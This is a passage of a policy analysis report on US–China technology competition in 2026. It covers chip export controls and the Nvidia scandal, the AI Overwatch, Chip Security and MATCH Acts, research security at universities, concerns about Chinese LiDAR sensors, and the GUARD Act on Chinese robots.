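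On 14 July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been "very few shipments" of chips compared with the number of licences. Burnham argued in a brief for FDD that even small sales would help the Chinese military and give Chinese firms time to switch to domestic chips. But so few were sold that the policy didn't test whether H200s would keep Chinese labs reliant on Nvidia, as ITIF hoped, or help them catch up, as Burnham feared.

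### The Nvidia scandal and the bills in Congress

The politics of chip export controls changed in November 2026, after reports that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Singleton responded on 10 November with an article listed on FDD's *Nvidia* page as "The Huang honey-trap scandal sends a message about chip-export controls". Its introductory line urged Democrats and Republicans to work together to stop China winning the AI race.

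Jensen Huang resigned that week. On 16 November, the administration began requiring licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It also barred China from renting large quantities of chips that it couldn't legally buy, and restored limits meant to keep Chinese shell companies from having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, a day after Trump called for his return, as Orton reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026). Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang.

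The administration loosened and then tightened its chip policy in less than a year, without a new law either time. This supports Singleton's point that executive controls don't last. It also shows that they can be introduced quickly, since the November rule came within days of the scandal, while the bills he favoured had been in Congress for months.

Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, argued that the scandal justified targeted enforcement but not broader limits, because sweeping restrictions would weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors. The Megaspeed case gives some support to each side. Better checks on the company might have caught it, but it also benefited from a rule that exempted firms based in Singapore.

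In April, FDD Action had asked Congress to put the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act into a must-pass bill such as the annual defence authorisation. By July, lawmakers were moving to add three export control measures to it, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval that the three bills needed to join the package, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. They would work as follows:

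- **AI Overwatch Act:** bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **Chip Security Act:** have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- **MATCH Act:** restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

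None of the three had become law by 5 December, though McGuire expected Congress to pass them by the end of the year. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, was more cautious. He put the chance that at least a couple would pass at up to 65 per cent in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

Negotiators had also softened the part of the MATCH Act that FDD Action considered most important, so that ASML could still service restricted machines in China with US government permission. A strict administration could refuse every request, but a president who wanted a deal with Beijing could approve them, and the servicing of Huawei's machines would again be negotiable at a summit.

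## Research and testimony on Chinese access to American universities and markets

Singleton has written for years about what China gains from American universities and what it sells to American buyers. Most of these dealings are legal, so he has asked Congress for new rules, mainly more disclosure by universities and restrictions on certain Chinese products.

### Partnerships with Chinese universities

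Singleton's 2021 monograph for FDD, *The Middle Kingdom Meets Higher Education*, identified 28 American universities and schools in 19 states that had academic and research partnerships with Chinese institutions serving China's defence establishment. The Chinese partners supported intelligence work, nuclear weapons and cyberespionage, according to an FDD press release (2021).

The monograph also covered Confucius Institutes, centres sponsored by the Chinese government that teach language and culture abroad. FDD's *FAQ* (2021) said they spread Beijing's preferred political narratives. Many have since closed, but Singleton told the Senate in March 2026 that successor programmes remained.

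The press release named Texas A&M, where Singleton earned his master's degree, among the American universities with such ties. In another text for FDD, he accused the university of "lip service" and wrote that the law didn't require universities to check a foreign partner's background, consult the government or publish details of the partnership. They could even work with a Chinese university on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that it considers a threat to American interests.

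The count of 28 shows that the ties existed, but it doesn't measure what China gained from them. An academic partnership can be a language course or a shared laboratory, and these carry very different risks.

In *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report that Singleton cited to the Senate, the House Select Committee on China counted more than 700 publications that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved partners tied to China's defence research and industry. They made up just over half of the publications it found with both Pentagon support and Chinese partners.

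This is better evidence, because it shows that American defence money supports work with institutions close to the Chinese military. But anyone can read a published paper, so China gains from taking part only through what its researchers learn along the way, such as laboratory techniques and unpublished results, and a count of papers can't measure that.

### Foreign money and disclosure

Singleton (2023), in *Exposing the Dangers of the Influence of Foreign Adversaries on College Campuses*, told a House committee that China was "by far the most prolific offender" in exploiting American universities. By his Senate testimony in March 2026, he had better financial data, from the Education Department's new database. Universities had reported about $405 million in transactions with organisations on US government watchlists:

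- **Entity List:** about $213 million.
- **Section 1286 list**, the Pentagon's list of foreign research institutions that raise security concerns: about $184 million.
- **Section 1260H list**, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies: about $49 million.

These amounts add up to more than $405 million, presumably because some organisations are on more than one list.

Singleton also reported that universities had disclosed about $6.8 billion in gifts and contracts from China and $8.8 billion from Qatar. Even if every organisation on the watchlists were Chinese, the $405 million would be only about 6 per cent of the Chinese total, so most of the disclosed Chinese money came from sources Washington had not listed. Singleton said the figures didn't necessarily mean that universities had done anything wrong, but he warned that disclosures were often incomplete and that donors could hide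 behind intermediaries, so the true share could be higher.

He asked Congress to lower the $250,000 reporting threshold, require clearer identification of donors and fund the database permanently. Under his proposals, universities that receive federal research money would have to run research security offices and publish their significant partnerships with organisations from "countries of concern", along with the checks they had made. Universities that refused should expect to lose the money. Nonprofits with substantial foreign government funding would also have to disclose it.

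In a June article for The Hill, *Congress should bring campus transparency into the defense bill*, Singleton (2026) argued that lawmakers should use the annual defence bill to fix the weak disclosure rules. He cited two House committees' findings that hundreds of millions of dollars in taxpayer-funded research had contributed to China's military and technological progress.

Singleton told the Senate that disclosure would not be a heavy burden because universities already track their income and contracts. This argument is convincing for gifts but less so for research partnerships, because a university would have to investigate a Chinese laboratory's military ties and publicly defend its conclusion, often without the intelligence that a government agency has. Singleton acknowledged part of this problem and wanted agencies to give universities clearer guidance and share information about risky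 partners.

### Open research and Chinese scholars

Critics worry that this kind of scrutiny will drive away talented researchers and cast suspicion on people of Chinese descent. At a July 2026 hearing on research security, Select Committee Democrats (2026) focused on how the Trump administration's budget cuts and policies were scaring away leading talent. According to Legis1, Representative Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, challenged a witness at an earlier hearing on Chinese espionage over old social media posts that called for stripping Chinese Americans of their citizenship. Singleton did not testify at that earlier hearing.

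In his Senate testimony, Singleton said Chinese students and scholars should not face "blanket suspicion" and that many contribute enormously to the United States by staying after their studies. He proposed extra visa checks based on an applicant's university rather than nationality, covering universities that are on government watchlists or are known to support military-civil fusion.

The effect would depend on which universities count. *Universities and the Chinese Defense Technology Workforce*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that the vast majority of China's civilian universities appear to have at least some connection to the defence industry. If any connection were enough, the checks would cover most applicants from Chinese universities and work much like a rule based on nationality. Singleton's wording allows this version, but it also allows a narrower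 rule limited to published lists, which would let applicants find out in advance whether it applied to them.

Singleton also pointed out that Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services when asked. That requirement applies to Chinese citizens from every university, including those with no military ties, so it supports screening by nationality, which he rejected, more than it supports his own proposal.

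### LiDAR and the risk of hidden code

Singleton has also studied Chinese technology products. He was the sole author of *Biotech Battlefield*, a report on genomics that FDD published on 15 January 2025. He and Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at FDD, wrote *Laser Focus* (2024), an FDD memo published on 2 December about LiDAR, the laser sensors Singleton later raised in his March 2025 testimony. According to Security Boulevard's *Chinese-Made LiDAR Systems a National Security Risk, Think Tank Says* (2024), they said that Chinese sensors were already widely deployed in civilian and military networks, including in the United States, and often formed essential parts of transport, public safety and utility systems.

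In their scenario, an American buyer chooses a Chinese sensor, perhaps because it is cheaper, and connects it to one of these systems. The manufacturer could hide malicious code or a back door in the sensor's advanced custom chip, and such a "hardware trojan" is hard to detect. Chinese law lets Beijing order the company to cooperate, so the state could use the sensor to spy or disable it in a crisis. The memo also warned that lasers on satellites could trip or disable sensors across large areas in a fraction of a second, according to *Chinese lidar sensors pose hacking risk to US defence equipment, says report*, a Reuters story reposted by Carsifu.

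CSIS's *Mapping a Trade Tool Kit for National and Economic Security* called fears about data collection "likely exaggerated". It cited the Chinese manufacturer Hesai, which says its sensors are closed systems that don't connect to the internet and so can't send data. Hesai has an obvious interest in saying so, and a sensor without its own connection can still pass data to the vehicle or network it serves. Independent tests could check for ordinary connections but would be less likely to find a well-hidden trojan.

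The satellite scenario is a weaker argument for banning Chinese sensors. If the laser only blinds sensors, American ones could be just as vulnerable. The manufacturer's nationality would matter only if the laser triggered something hidden inside the sensor.

The memo recommended that Congress ban the procurement of Chinese LiDAR. Lawmakers had already proposed bans covering the Defense Department and the Department of Transportation, according to Airforce Technology. Singleton told Reuters that "the obvious long term costs of sabotage and surveillance far outweigh the savings". That comparison requires an estimate of how likely sabotage is and how much damage it would do, which his remark did not include.

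In September 2025, Singleton and Burnham wrote about LiDAR again after a military parade in Beijing. They noted LiDAR sensors on tanks, unmanned ground vehicles and robotic scouts, and concluded that Beijing now saw the technology as fundamental to its military (FDD, 2025). FDD Action (2025) used their analysis to urge Congress to treat LiDAR as a strategic technology.

A second argument, based on the parade, is that American purchases may support an industry that equips the Chinese military, even if no exported sensor contains malicious code. But on this argument, a ban would help only to the extent that the industry depends on American customers, and Chinese manufacturers would still have their home market.

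### The bill on Chinese robots

On 3 June 2026, three House members introduced the GUARD Act (H.R. 9129), which would apply similar reasoning to humanoid and four-legged robots. FDD lists the announcement, *Moolenaar, Obernolte, McClellan Introduce Legislation to Ban Dangerous Chinese Robots* (2026), among Singleton's media appearances. Such announcements normally quote a bill's supporters, so he presumably backed it, but FDD's entry doesn't quote him.

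Under the bill, national security agencies would review robots made in China and other countries that Washington considers adversaries. Any that posed an unacceptable risk would go on the Covered List, which the Federal Communications Commission uses to keep dangerous communications equipment off the American market. If the agencies didn't review a robot within a year, restrictions would apply automatically, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026).

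The deadline would stop agencies from putting off a difficult decision. It could also shut out a harmless robot because the government lacked the staff to inspect it.

The bill's sponsors had commercial as well as security reasons. According to Ripon Advance's *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports* (2026), Moolenaar said subsidised Chinese companies were flooding the market with artificially cheap robots and could bankrupt American companies. The House Select Committee on China's *Endorsements for the GUARD Act* includes one from the head of Agility Robotics, which would face less competition if the government barred Chinese humanoids. The company's commercial interest doesn't make the security concern false, but it is a reason to want evidence from sources with no stake in robot sales.

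Parts of the proposal moved quickly. Chen (2026) reports in *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* that on 22 July the House passed its version of the annual defence bill, which would ban the military from using Chinese robots. The bill would also make the Pentagon start deciding whether to seek a nationwide ban, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026).

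Six days later, the FCC also acted. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar on the FCC's Move to Block New Chinese Robots* (2026) refers to Chinese robots in its title but to a ban on "foreign-made robots" in its text. The difference matters for costs, because a ban on all foreign robots would also exclude those from allied countries. Moolenaar still wanted Congress to pass the GUARD Act so that a later administration couldn't easily reverse the policy. According to the Select Committee, a House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September. No record of a later vote was found.

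### The September 2026 hearing on import controls

On 16 September 2026, the House Select Committee on China held a hearing on import controls as a response to Chinese industrial policy and supply chain threats. It called Singleton; Oren Cass, founder and chief economist of the policy group American Compass; and Peter Harrell, a senior fellow at CFR and visiting scholar at Georgetown's law school. The committee's notice, *Import Controls* (2026), lists only the witnesses and arrangements, and CFR summarised only Harrell's testimony. Neither shows which products Singleton wanted to restrict, what test he would apply, which legal powers he would use or how far the witnesses disagreed.

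Singleton's earlier proposals were narrower than the GUARD Act, which could keep a product out of the whole country. He recommended a procurement ban for LiDAR and, in March 2025, asked for limits on high-risk Chinese technology in critical infrastructure. An import ban does the most to stop Chinese equipment from spreading, but it also prevents private buyers from choosing a product for uses where sabotage would do little harm.

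Harrell (2026), in *Testimony From Peter Harrell on Tools to Counter the CCP's Industrial Policy*, argued for acting before Chinese products become established. He said that Chinese internet-connected vehicles had risen from a low single-digit share of new sales to 20–25 per cent within 18 to 24 months in Europe and other open markets. He expected robots to follow the path of drones, where China built up the entire industry and the United States is now paying heavily to recreate it.

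The car figures are good evidence that waiting could make restrictions harder to impose, since governments would face more owners, dealers and suppliers who would lose from them. The figures provide no evidence about whether the cars are dangerous. They also show how much buyers wanted the cars, which is a rough sign of what American consumers give up when they can't buy them.

Harrell recommended a government survey to identify which goods the United States depends on imports for, and which of those come mainly from China rather than from allies or a range of suppliers. The survey would measure American dependence, which the world market shares in Singleton's March 2025 testimony could not.

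Import controls are also easy to avoid. Some exporters illegally relabel Chinese goods as Vietnamese, for example, and customs officers can try to catch them using trade data. Others legally ship Chinese parts to a third country for final assembly, and American law then usually treats the finished product as coming from that country. Harrell suggested that rules for high-risk products should also consider where the parts come from. That would close the legal route, but American companies that rely on Chinese parts might have to redesign their products or find new suppliers.

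Harrell also warned against moving too fast. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, and he said that American dependencies had built up over 15 to 20 years and that the United States couldn't end them overnight without shutting down its own factories. He wanted the government to fund new suppliers, research and worker training alongside any restrictions. Import controls would therefore cost taxpayers money as well as raise prices for buyers.

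The following week, while Xi Jinping was in Washington, a Republican and a Democrat spoke on the Senate floor on 24 September to urge action on a bill to restrict Chinese vehicles, according to Roll Call's *Vote on Chinese car imports bill sought as Xi meets with Trump* (2026).

### Costs and security benefits

A Cato Institute witness told a House subcommittee that the tariffs imposed since 2025 had cost roughly $1,000 per household in one year. That figure covers broad tariffs, many of them on goods from allies, so it is little help in estimating the cost of a ban on one type of Chinese product. A narrow ban should cost the country much less overall, but it can be harder on the buyers it affects, because they have to pay for an alternative or do without. Under a tariff, they could still buy the product, and the government would collect revenue.

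The case for restrictions is strongest for products that connect to critical systems, are hard to inspect and have affordable alternatives. A Chinese robot in a power station meets the first two conditions better than one in a warehouse. Restricting robots also costs less now than it will once businesses depend on them. The head of a trade association for uncrewed vehicles told Congress in July that the market for humanoid and four-legged robots is still relatively new, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). But acting early means acting before there is much evidence of harm, and a ban would deny American companies cheap machines while they are learning to use them.

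Singleton and Montgomery say Chinese LiDAR sensors are already widespread in the United States. If they are right about hidden code, a ban on new purchases would not remove the danger from sensors already installed. Replacing those sensors would cost more than a ban, and cities and utilities would need to know which ones to replace first and who would pay.
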